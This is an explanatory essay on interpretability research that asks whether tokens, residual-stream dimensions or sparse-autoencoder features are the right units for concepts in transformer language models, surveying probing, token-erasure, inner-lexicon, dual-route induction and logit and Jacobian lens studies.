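# Tokens, dimensions and features as candidate units of concepts in language models

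## What a unit of meaning would be in a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Everything between the input and the prediction consists of numbers. Some of those numbers must carry information about cities, verb tenses and Albert Einstein, because the predictions depend on such things. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal workings, want to know how the numbers divide into meaningful parts.

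Tokens, dimensions and features are the three obvious candidates for a unit of meaning in a language model. A model's tokens are the strings that make up its input and output text. Its dimensions are the numbered coordinates of its internal vectors. Its features are concepts as the model is thought to represent them, usually as directions in the space of those vectors. Researchers look for features with a second network that learns a long list of directions. The difficulty of identifying a unit of meaning is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed how a concept can spread across many units of a network instead of occupying one.

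### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture as a series of additions to a running vector, which makes it fairly easy to see where a concept would have to be represented.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. Each token has a number that identifies its row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per token. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use for experiments, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each.

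That row is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it, in two steps:

- x_mid = x_old + attention(x_old and the vectors at earlier positions)
- x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions. For the current position, an attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the current vector. In "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "of", and only attention can bring information about the tower to that vector.

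The MLP block (also "feed-forward block") works on one position at a time. A learned matrix turns the 768 numbers into a longer list, 3,072 of them in GPT-2 small. A nonlinear function then acts on each number separately, for instance by pushing negative values to or near zero. The results are the activations of the block's neurons, and a second matrix converts them back into 768 numbers. Ferrando and colleagues write this last step as a sum, n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …, where n₁ is the activation of neuron 1 and w₁ is that neuron's fixed vector. Each neuron therefore adds its vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

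Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values that come directly out of a nonlinearity applied to each number separately, and "dimension" for single values anywhere else. People often mix the two up. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and no neurons, while the twelve MLP blocks have 36,864 neurons in total.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. Tokens therefore appear only at the model's input and output, with only vectors in between.

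### Dimensions and directions

A vector with two coordinates can be drawn as an arrow, with dimension 1 on the horizontal axis and dimension 2 on the vertical axis. In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), the concept "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and the concept "jump" has [0.6, 1.8]. The arrow for "dogs" points right and slightly below the horizontal axis, while the arrow for "jump" points steeply up and to the right. The vector for the sentence "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

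Neither arrow lies on an axis. Dimension 1 of the sentence is 2.6, of which 2.0 comes from "dogs" and 0.6 from "jump", but these shares can't be recovered from that number alone. Using both dimensions makes it possible to isolate "dogs". Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.8 and the second by −0.6, then adding the products, gives 3.78 for "dogs", 0 for "jump" and 3.78 for "dogs jump". This sum measures how far a vector extends along a slanted line at right angles to "jump", so "jump" contributes nothing to it.

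A dimension is one of the axes of a space, and a direction is any line through the origin. A flat sheet has two dimensions but infinitely many directions, of which at most two can be perpendicular to each other. Similarly, a space of 768 dimensions can have at most 768 directions that are all perpendicular to each other.

Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on what the network does with them. Ferrando and colleagues describe a network that multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. Rotating the intermediate vectors by any angle and building the reverse rotation into the second matrix changes the coordinates but leaves the output the same, so no single coordinate can have a meaning that matters to the computation. If a function acts on each number separately, as in the MLP block, such a rotation would generally change the output, which makes the axes special (a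 "privileged basis"). No such function acts directly on the residual stream. Its axes may still turn out to be special in trained models, but establishing that takes measurement.

### Concepts, and three claims about them

Here, a concept is a property, entity or category that a model represents and can use, such as "Einstein", "past tense" or "is a city". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives cat, plus, election and Golden Gate Bridge as examples, and distinguishes concepts from propositions, which are true or false. A model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a perfect inventory of a model's concepts would not show how the model combines them on a given occasion.

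More formal definitions differ on where concepts are located. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) places them in the process that produces text, and defines a concept as a hidden variable, such as tense, with a limited set of values, each of which is an attribute that people can understand. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) places them in the model, and treats a feature as a distinction that the model has learned because it helps with the task. For example, the model will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so improves its prediction of the next token, but not otherwise. The second definition seems better for judging an inventory, because the first makes every concept intelligible to people by definition, and a distinction that helps to predict text may have no word in any human language.

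People who report finding a concept inside a model may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence. They may mean that the concept is *readable* from an activation (the vector at some point in the network), that the model *uses* it, or that it is a *unit* of the model's own representation.

Readability is the easiest to show. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard method, in which researchers record a model's vectors and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. If the probe does well, the vectors carry information about the property. But the score also depends on the probe itself and its training data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can do well merely by memorising individual words. Researchers therefore run control tasks, in which they give words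 random labels and check how well the same probe learns them. If it learns these well too, its performance mostly reflects its own capacity.

A model may not use all the information that a probe can read from its vectors. Handwriting can reveal that a letter's author is left-handed, but someone reading the letter for its news doesn't use that information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues found the direction from which a probe could read a property, removed it from the vectors, and measured how much the model's performance changed. If performance stays about the same, the model probably wasn't using the information.

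Philosophers have also separated information from use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 proposal, which has a criterion for each and also requires that a representation can be wrong. The 2025 paper drops this last condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task. The disagreement matters in practice when, for example, a direction labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" becomes active on a text about some other red bridge. Either the model has made a mistake or the label is too narrow, and one can't tell which without a view of what the direction is for.

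A concept can be readable from a model's vectors and used by the model without being a unit. For example, an imaginary model could store colour on one axis (blue = 1, red = 0) and shape on the other (square = 1, circle = 0). A blue square is then at (1, 1), a blue circle at (1, 0), a red square at (0, 1) and a red circle at (0, 0). Measured along the diagonal, the blue square scores 1.41, the blue circle and the red square 0.71 each, and the red circle 0, so a probe with a threshold at 1 identifies blue squares without error. Removing the diagonal component from the blue square's vector leaves (0, 0), the vector of a red circle, so anything the model does specially for blue squares will stop. "Blue square" therefore passes both the reading test and the removal test, even though the model only has one unit for blue and another for square.

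Published definitions do not always distinguish these claims. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) requires decodability and causal impact, which seems to match the distinction between readability and use. But it defines decodability as reading the concept out as "a unique, distinctly separable representation", and even a perfect probe score, which the diagonal in the imaginary model would get, cannot show that a representation is unique.

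### Five tests for an inventory

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) proposes that an ideal set of units would be unique, complete and atomic, and calls such a set *canonical*. According to the paper, researchers first hoped to find such units in neurons and attention heads, and later in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn long lists of directions from a model's vectors. The paper's experiments count against SAEs providing a canonical set. A canonical set could still be unreadable to people or irrelevant to what the model does, so candidate units should also be tested for readability and relevance.

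**The list of units should be unique.** Chemists anywhere who separate substances by chemical means end up with the same list of elements. Lists of colours vary between languages. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue where English has one, and neither division is wrong. A list of units for a language model is unique if two researchers, or two runs of one method, arrive at the same entries. If they don't, the list partly reflects the method.

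An inventory of concepts is **complete** if it includes everything the model represents. In a weaker sense, it is complete if its entries are enough to rebuild the model's vectors. The 768 coordinates of a vector in GPT-2 small rebuild it perfectly, but so would its coordinates along any other 768 perpendicular axes. Being able to rebuild the vectors is therefore no evidence that the inventory contains any concepts.

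An **atomic** unit cannot be divided into smaller units that are still meaningful at the same level. In chemistry, water is not atomic in this sense because it divides into hydrogen and oxygen. Gold is, because although it divides into protons, neutrons and electrons, none of these has the chemistry of gold or any other metal. Leask and colleagues illustrate the idea with objects that come in three colours and three shapes. A list of six entries, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every object, and so can a list of nine, one for each combination. Only the list of six is atomic, since each combination divides into a colour and a shape. However, describing a blue square takes two active entries from the list of six and only one from the list of nine. SAEs are trained to use few active entries, which favours the list of nine.

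A unit should be **intelligible**, meaning that a person can work out what it represents. A machine might sort paint samples into numbered drawers consistently, yet no person could work out what the samples in drawer 17 have in common. The drawers might be unique, complete and atomic but still useless as an explanation. Intelligibility depends on the reader as much as on the units, since a unit that baffles one reader may make sense to a specialist.

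An inventory should list units that the model uses, so that changing one changes the model's behaviour in the way its meaning would lead one to expect. For comparison, any colour on a computer screen can be described by its hue, saturation and brightness, or by its amounts of red, green and blue. Each description can be converted into the other without loss, but only the second matches how the screen works, because the screen has red, green and blue lights and none for hue.

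An inventory of units can fail some of these criteria and still be useful, as colour names are to painters. Leask and colleagues themselves recommend choosing the size of a sparse autoencoder to suit the task.

### The candidates by size

The entries in an SAE's list are called *latents*. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use that word to distinguish the learned directions from the conceptual features that a model is hypothesised to have. The distinction matters when counting them. Leask and colleagues worked with eight SAEs with lists of different lengths, all for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

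Qwen3.5-9B, developed by Alibaba's Qwen group, is our example of a current open model. Its model card lists the sizes. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs for every layer of the base version. In 24 of the model's 32 layers, a component named Gated DeltaNet replaces ordinary attention, but the vectors and the MLP blocks play the same roles as in GPT-2.

| | GPT-2 small | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
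| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50,257 | 248,320 (padded) |
| Dimensions of the residual stream | 768 | 4,096 |
| MLP neurons, all layers together | 36,864 | 393,216 |
| Latents in one SAE, for a single layer | 768 to 98,304 | 65,536 |
| Latents active at a time | 35 to 44 on average | at most 50 or 100, depending on the SAE |

("Padded" means that some rows of the table exist only to round its size up.)

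Tokens outnumber dimensions by about 65 to 1 in GPT-2 small and about 61 to 1 in Qwen3.5-9B. The unembedding scores each token along its own direction, so GPT-2 small needs 50,257 directions in a space where only 768 can be mutually perpendicular, and most of them must overlap. Given what the model can write about, it is hard to doubt that it represents more than 768 concepts, and if it does, they cannot each have their own axis.

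Having more concepts than dimensions rules out dimensions as the units only if each concept needs its own axis. The dimensions could instead represent every concept jointly, even if no single dimension represents a concept alone. For comparison, 768 on-off switches have 2⁷⁶⁸ possible settings. A popular account of how dimensions might do this is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular.

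The designers of a tokenizer choose its vocabulary size before the model has learned anything, and much of that size may reflect the variety of strings rather than the number of concepts. Qwen3.5, for example, supports 201 languages and dialects, and a vocabulary that serves many languages will contain several words for the same concept, such as "cat".

The number of latents in an SAE is also a choice, which researchers make after the model is trained. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents for the same layers of Google's Gemma 3 models. The counts also depend on how much of the model is covered. A vocabulary serves the whole model, whereas each SAE in *Qwen-Scope* covers a single layer. Qwen3.5-9B has two SAEs for each of its 32 layers, one that allows 50 active latents and one that allows 100. Together, these 64 SAEs have about 4.2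 million latents, and a concept that persists through many layers may well appear in many of them. For Gemma-2-2B, an older Google model, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 latents and 239,616 MLP neurons over 26 layers, but the ratio would be different with SAEs of another width.

The eight SAEs for GPT-2 small don't show a length at which every concept has an entry and longer lists stop helping. Their error in reconstructing the model's vectors falls from 2.72 for the shortest list to 1.14 for the longest, and the final doubling, from 49,152 latents to 98,304, still lowers it from 1.21. The gains do shrink, so the error may level off with even longer lists. But if layer 8 of GPT-2 small holds a definite number of concepts, at most one of the eight lists can be the right length.

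## The token vocabulary as a list of concepts

There is no such doubt about the length of a token vocabulary, since anyone with the tokenizer can print every entry. How closely the entries relate to concepts depends on how they were chosen.

### How byte-pair encoding picks tokens

Many language models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 families according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation systems of the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words. BPE starts from single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a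 new symbol, and repeats. The final vocabulary consists of the original characters plus one entry per merge, so a system can spell out a word when no larger units fit. The number of merges is the only setting.

Hugging Face's tutorial *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a corpus of five different words: "hug" (10 times), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair u + g occurs 20 times, in "hug", "pug" and "hugs", more often than p + u (17) or u + n (16), so the first merge creates the token "ug". "Pug" now consists of "p" and "ug", which lowers the count for p + u to 12 and makes u + n the most frequent pair.

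| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | pun |

The vocabulary now has eleven entries. "Pug" and "hugs" tie for the fifth merge, with 5 occurrences each, so the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. Hugging Face warns that its demonstration code and its software library break ties differently and so produce different vocabularies from the same text.

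The tokenizer chooses its tokens only by counting. "Hug" and "ug" are tokens because their letters often appear together. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them, so "bug" becomes "b" and "ug", while "thug" ends in the token "hug". Some splits match meaningful parts of a word. After learning from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the version by Sennrich and colleagues splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er", a root and a suffix. They had hoped for such splits because a translator can often work out a new word from its parts, but they note that not every split is of this kind.

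GPT-2's tokenizer works the same way, except that it starts with the 256 possible byte values instead of letters. Another 50,000 tokens from merges and one special token bring the total to 50,257.

### The case for tokens

Tokens do very well on uniqueness. Retraining the tokenizer might produce a different list, but a finished model has exactly one vocabulary. Tokens are the only candidate that two researchers studying the same model will agree on completely without training a second network or labelling anything.

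All of the model's input and output also passes through the vocabulary, so any concept that affects the model's behaviour must eventually change the probability of some token. This doesn't show that the vocabulary is a list of the model's concepts, just as the alphabet isn't a list of a novel's subjects even though the whole novel is written in it.

A better argument comes from the embedding matrix. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, liken its rows to the vectors of word2vec, an older method that gives nearby vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. If the row for "cat" lies near the row for "dog" and far from the row for "election", the "cat" row can be seen as the model's entry for cats. But closeness is only a rough guide to meaning, because "dog" and "leash" have similar vectors from occurring together, and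 words with opposite meanings tend to have similar vectors too.

This argument only covers tokens that are whole words, and most words are not single tokens. In every language that Haslett and Cai examined except English, the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each split most of the sampled words into several pieces. In English, the tokenizers split about a third of the sampled words, but two thirds of the words in a larger sample of 57,531. The view that tokens are units of concepts therefore requires the pieces to have meanings too.

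Haslett and Cai tested this on tens of thousands of words from each of 41 languages. For each language and tokenizer, they collected 100,000 pairs of each of three kinds. In the first kind, the two words share a token, as "baton" and "bathe" share the GPT-4 token "bat". In the second, they share letters that are not a token in either word, as "baton" and "glutton" share "ton", which is as long as "bat". The third kind is random pairs, such as "baton" and "dog". They then measured how close the two words in each pair lie in FastText and word2vec, which are independent of the GPT models.

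Words that share a token were more similar on average than words that share an equally long string, and both were more similar than random pairs. In Tagalog, for example, with the GPT-4 tokenizer and FastText, the average similarity was 0.201 for shared tokens, 0.178 for shared strings and 0.135 for random pairs. Over the 40 languages other than English, words with a shared token were about 1.1 times as similar as words with a shared string, and about 1.5 times as similar as random pairs. The advantage remained when the two words had no morpheme in common (a morpheme is a smallest meaningful part of a word, such as "pre" or "school"). The token "enc" begins a family of related words, including "encodings" and "encodified", even though it looks like a bad place to split them.

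The results depended heavily on the writing system. GPT-2's tokens were more informative than equally long strings only in the 26 languages that use the Latin alphabet. GPT-4's tokens were also more informative in Cyrillic, and GPT-4o's in most of the remaining scripts. For scripts that are rare in the training text, a token may be a single byte, less than one Arabic letter. Of the 36,337 Arabic words in the sample, 63% begin with the same byte, so this byte can hardly indicate what a word means.

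I would not read a ratio of 1.1 as evidence that tokens are concepts.

The study shows that a token often gives a hint about the word around it, which would be useful for rare words. But the token "bat" does not correspond to any concept that "baton" and "bathe" share. The study also measures what a model could learn from tokens. Its evidence that GPT-4 does learn this is a correlation with benchmark scores across languages, which the study describes as only suggestive.

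### Hard cases

Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Its tokenizer splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", and "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) uses these examples to show that a word's tokens can have little to do with its meaning. Several of these tokens are English words with unrelated meanings. If each token were a concept, "northeastern" would contain the pronoun "he" and the nautical term "astern", but neither north nor east. Capitalization also changes how a word is split, so "Hawaii" is two tokens but "hawaii" is four.

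BPE as Sennrich and colleagues designed it never joins symbols across a word boundary, so a name or idiom of several words cannot become a single token. This rules out "Neil Young", however often the name occurs, and "break a leg", whose meaning has nothing to do with breaking or legs.

A single token can also stand for several concepts. "Space" might be the start of "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station", but the embedding matrix has one row for all of them, so the model can only separate them later, using the context. Conversely, one concept has many names across languages. The French word for "duck" is "canard", which the GPT tokenizers split into "can" and "ard", so it shares a token with the English word "can" but none with "duck".

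Sequences of tokens can name concepts even when single tokens don't, as when "Neil" followed by "Young" identifies the singer. But the number of possible sequences has no useful limit, and almost none of them name anything, so somebody would have to decide which ones count. The vocabulary was attractive because it was a finished list. On this view it is more like a very large alphabet, and the list of concepts has to come from somewhere else. Two groups of researchers looked for that list inside the model.

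### Token erasure

Facts about an entity tend to collect at its last token. In "Star Wars", the vector at "Wars" is the first that can encode which films the text is about. Feucht and colleagues investigated whether the last token's vector also encodes the tokens themselves. They used 428,000 tokens of text to train linear probes for every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. The probes predicted the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next one. The researchers then tested the probes on thousands of prompts about known subjects that the model completed correctly, including 5,063 for Llama-2-7b.

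At the last token of a subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current token and the preceding ones dropped sharply in the early layers. The researchers had expected the opposite, that "Star" would be recorded at "Wars". In a summary, they place the loss at around layer 10 of 32. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a subject. The last tokens of ordinary words that span several tokens, such as "intermittent", showed the same pattern as names. Single-token subjects did not show it. The token before them belongs to a different word, and the probes could still identify it almost every time. The effect, which the researchers call *token erasure*, therefore seems to occur when the model joins several tokens into one item.

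"Erasure" may be too strong a word, because a more complicated probe might read information that a linear probe can't. The probes also don't show what replaces the tokens. The paper's term "footprint" seems right, since the process is inferred from the trace it leaves.

They also tried to use the footprint to list the items. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, they defined an erasure score:

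ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that the probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. The sum runs over every position t in the sequence and over the two tokens before it (i = −1 and i = −2). Terms for tokens inside the sequence are added, and terms for tokens outside it are subtracted. The term δ(q, 0) raises the score when the last token's probability drops at its own position. For "Calgary", which is split into "Cal", "g" and "ary", a high score requires the probabilities of all three tokens to drop at the end of the word. The fragment "g" plus "ary" scores lower because the probability of "Cal", which lies outside the fragment, drops too.

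This method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were multi-token names or words. It found under 2% of all such names and words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary has four times as many tokens, it recovered about 900 sequences, and only 5% were multi-token names or words. Others were phrases like "gold medalists" or pieces of computer code, and some look like mistakes, such as "game goes in extra time, if the scored". There is no correct list to compare these with, so an odd entry could be either a real unit of the model or an error of the method. The probes are fairly convincing evidence that something happens at the ends of words, but the list is not usable as an inventory of the model's units.

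### Looking for whole words

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of the whole word, rather than for the loss of information about its tokens. They call combining tokens into a word *detokenization*, and the store of words that this process seems to draw on an *inner lexicon*.

"From Tokens to Words" first tested whether Llama-2-7b represents words differently from nonsense. The test used 10,000 English words of two to four tokens, and nonwords made by shuffling the words' tokens while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier labelled each vector as a word or a nonword by comparing it with its nearest neighbours. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89% by layer 13. On vectors from the second-to-last token it was only 61%, which suggests that the difference depends on the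 word being complete.

One experiment tested whether the vector at the last token of a multi-token word represents the whole word. It put this vector in place of the word in a new prompt that asks the model to repeat the word twice. If the vector represents the whole word, the model should be able to write out all of its tokens. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model did so for 64% of the words. In most successful cases, three to five layers of processing were enough, though some words needed up to 15. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

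Words that fail this test may still be in the lexicon. The test requires the model to process a vector from a middle layer as if it were an input embedding, which never happens in training, and a word could fail for that reason alone. Success is more informative, because it shows that one vector holds enough information to identify a word that has no token, in a form the model can use. It still doesn't show that the word was stored anywhere, since the model could assemble "unhappiness" from its parts each time.

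Some of the evidence does favour storage. Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est", cut them in two, and looked at what each MLP block adds to the vector at the second piece. In about 5% of layers, the addition resembled the embedding of the whole word. When they removed only those additions, the share of words they could identify from the vector fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number at random made almost no difference. They also cut the names of countries in two and asked for the capital. The model answered 88% correctly with nothing removed, 74% after random removals, and 41% after removing the additions that matched the country's name. So the MLP blocks supply something the model needs to treat the pieces as a word. Attention seems to contribute before that, since the last piece of a word gives high weight to the earlier pieces in the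 first two or three layers, and then very little.

Kaplan and colleagues describe this lexicon as "soft", because the model may combine several vectors to form a word and may retrieve the same word in more than one layer. A word such as "patrolling" may therefore not be stored in any single place.

Feucht and colleagues found that the tokens of a word become hard to read from its last vector, yet Kaplan and colleagues got the model to write out those tokens from the same vector. The model's later layers may convert the word back into tokens, much as a person who remembers the word "rhythm" as a whole can spell it when asked without having kept the letters in mind. In that case, the two findings are compatible, and both suggest that the model has a representation of the word that is distinct from a record of its spelling.

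### Copying words and copying tokens

Neither study shows whether the model uses both kinds of representation in ordinary tasks. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, investigated this with the simple task of copying text from earlier in the prompt. Earlier research had found attention heads, called induction heads, that copy one token at a time. These heads could not easily explain how a model translates "potatoes", which is two tokens, into its French equivalent, which is four.

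To find heads that copy whole words, researchers placed a word such as "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", after a run of random tokens, then repeated the run. They recorded each attention head's output at the end of the repeat, just before "waxwing" was due again. They inserted that output at the same position in a second prompt, where the word did not occur in the first half, and measured whether "ax" became more likely once the model had read "w". A head that carries the whole word raises this probability, whereas one that copies only the next token should not. For comparison, they used random tokens to find the heads that copy the next token.

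The two scores did not correlate, and few heads ranked high on both. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. Before copying "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads gave most weight to "window" and the concept heads to "ane".

The researchers then disabled each group by replacing its outputs with their averages. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the concept heads damaged the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but not its ability to copy text literally. Disabling the token heads ruined its copying of random tokens but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences instead of copying them exactly, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". Under the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent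 expression. Results were similar for OLMo-2-7b, but less clear for Pythia-6.9b when the token heads were disabled.

Another experiment addresses the case of one concept with several names. The authors took the outputs of the 80 top concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", so the insertion changed the meaning of the output without changing its language. Copying an Italian token could not have this effect, so the heads must carry something less specific than a token. The authors caution that these representations probably lean towards English, the language the models were mostly trained on.

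This is better evidence than the probes provide, because it concerns what the model uses. Tokens still matter, since copying a random string requires the exact tokens, and the model has heads that do this. The two groups of heads aren't perfectly separate. Some heads attend to both the next token and the end of the word, and the groups are harder to tell apart on single-token words. All of these models have between 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest current systems may divide the work between heads differently.

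### Models without a fixed tokenizer

A language model doesn't need a learned vocabulary. ByT5, which Google researchers introduced in 2021, reads text as raw bytes. The 256 possible values of a byte are not a plausible list of concepts. If such a model can write sensibly about potatoes, its concepts must come from somewhere other than its input units.

Good results from byte models would show that concepts don't require a matching token vocabulary, but tokens might still play a part in the concepts of a model that has them, since two models could represent the same things in different ways. Poor results from byte models would also be weak evidence for tokens. Sennrich and colleagues point out that shorter units make a text longer, which takes more computation and requires a network to carry information over greater distances. A byte model could perform worse for those reasons even if tokens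 had no meaning.

Changing the tokens of a single model is a more direct test, and Kaplan and colleagues did this by both splitting and merging tokens. They had Llama-2-7b match countries with their capitals, using country names that were normally single tokens. Splitting each name in two lowered accuracy from 95% to 88%, so the model could still usually identify the country without the token it had trained on. They also added single tokens for words that had previously needed several, building the new embeddings from the model's internal vectors and leaving its existing parameters unchanged. Its accuracy at predicting the next token on Wikipedia text went from 52.2% to 51.9%. The concept of a country can hardly be identical to a token if the model can usually identify the country without it, but the seven-point drop suggests that the usual token still makes this easiest.

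## Internal directions named by tokens

A token could still be the natural name for a concept, even if the model can recognise the concept without it. The unembedding gives every token its own direction in the residual stream. Suppose a model is answering a question about spiders, and its residual stream vector extends far along the direction for "spider" although the word occurs in neither the question nor the answer. The token then names something the model represents, so tokens would also be units in a second sense, as labels for internal directions.

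### The logit lens

The simplest way to look for such directions is to apply the unembedding before the model has finished. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 as the *logit lens* (a logit is a token's score before the softmax):

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here h is the vector at some layer, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding, and W_U is the unembedding. The result ranks all tokens as if the remaining layers did nothing. This assumption is partly justified because each layer adds to the same running vector, and what it adds is still there at the end unless a later layer alters it.

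The method assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), this assumption often fails in early layers, where the rankings are unreliable, and the method doesn't work at all on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. A later variant, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that the ranking matches the model's final prediction. This helps it predict the output, but doesn't necessarily show what the model represents in the intermediate layers.

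### The Jacobian lens, step by step

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) replaced the assumption with a measurement in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, ranks tokens by the average effect a vector would have on what the model writes now or later. Most of their results are for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

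A small change to one coordinate of the vector at some layer and position slightly shifts every coordinate of the final vector, at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j is the shift in final coordinate i per unit of change in coordinate j, so a residual stream with d dimensions has a d × d Jacobian.

The same change has different effects in different texts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over every position t in a text, every position t′ from t onwards, and a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

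J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t)

The average is meant to isolate a general tendency to say a word from the use the model makes of a concept in one particular text. It leaves a single matrix for each layer, which stands in for all the layers after it:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, this is the logit lens again.

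A token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ is its row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes this vector as v = J_ℓᵀu, where u is the token's direction at the output, and shows that a small step along v raises the token's score more, on average, than a step of the same size in any other direction.

A toy model with two dimensions shows the difference between the lenses. Suppose the output direction for "cat" is (1, 0), and later layers add half of the second coordinate to the first and leave the second unchanged. The J-lens vector for "cat" is then (1, 0.5). Ignoring the rescaling, the vector (0, 2) scores 0 for "cat" under the logit lens but 1 under the J-lens, because later layers will add 1 to its first coordinate, which is the "cat" direction.

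Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next word. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions and large on arithmetic, rhyme and multilingual prompts. On a question about the colour of a planet, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" after fragments such as "vah" in earlier layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" without first showing "color" or "Mars". On the two-step questions, removing a concept's J-lens direction disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing its direction under either of the other lenses.

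The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens may be smaller in other settings. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied both lenses to the open model Minerva-7B to look for answers that the model suppressed. In the main band of middle layers, these answers appeared in the J-lens readings on 25 prompts and in the logit lens readings on 21. At one position in a question about the Mona Lisa, the J-lens showed competing painters at 16% of the model's depth, while the logit lens showed nothing related. The two readings there were almost indistinguishable from 64% onwards.

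### A short list of active vectors

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and together they usually span the whole space, so any activation is a combination of them in infinitely many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only combinations of a few vectors in positive amounts:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

They call the set of all vectors that have exactly this form the *J-space*. A search algorithm finds the combination closest to a given activation. This combination is the activation's J-space part, and the rest of the activation is the remainder.

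The value of k is the number of vectors after which adding another improves the approximation no more than adding a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median k was about 25. These vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of the variation between activations lies outside the J-space.

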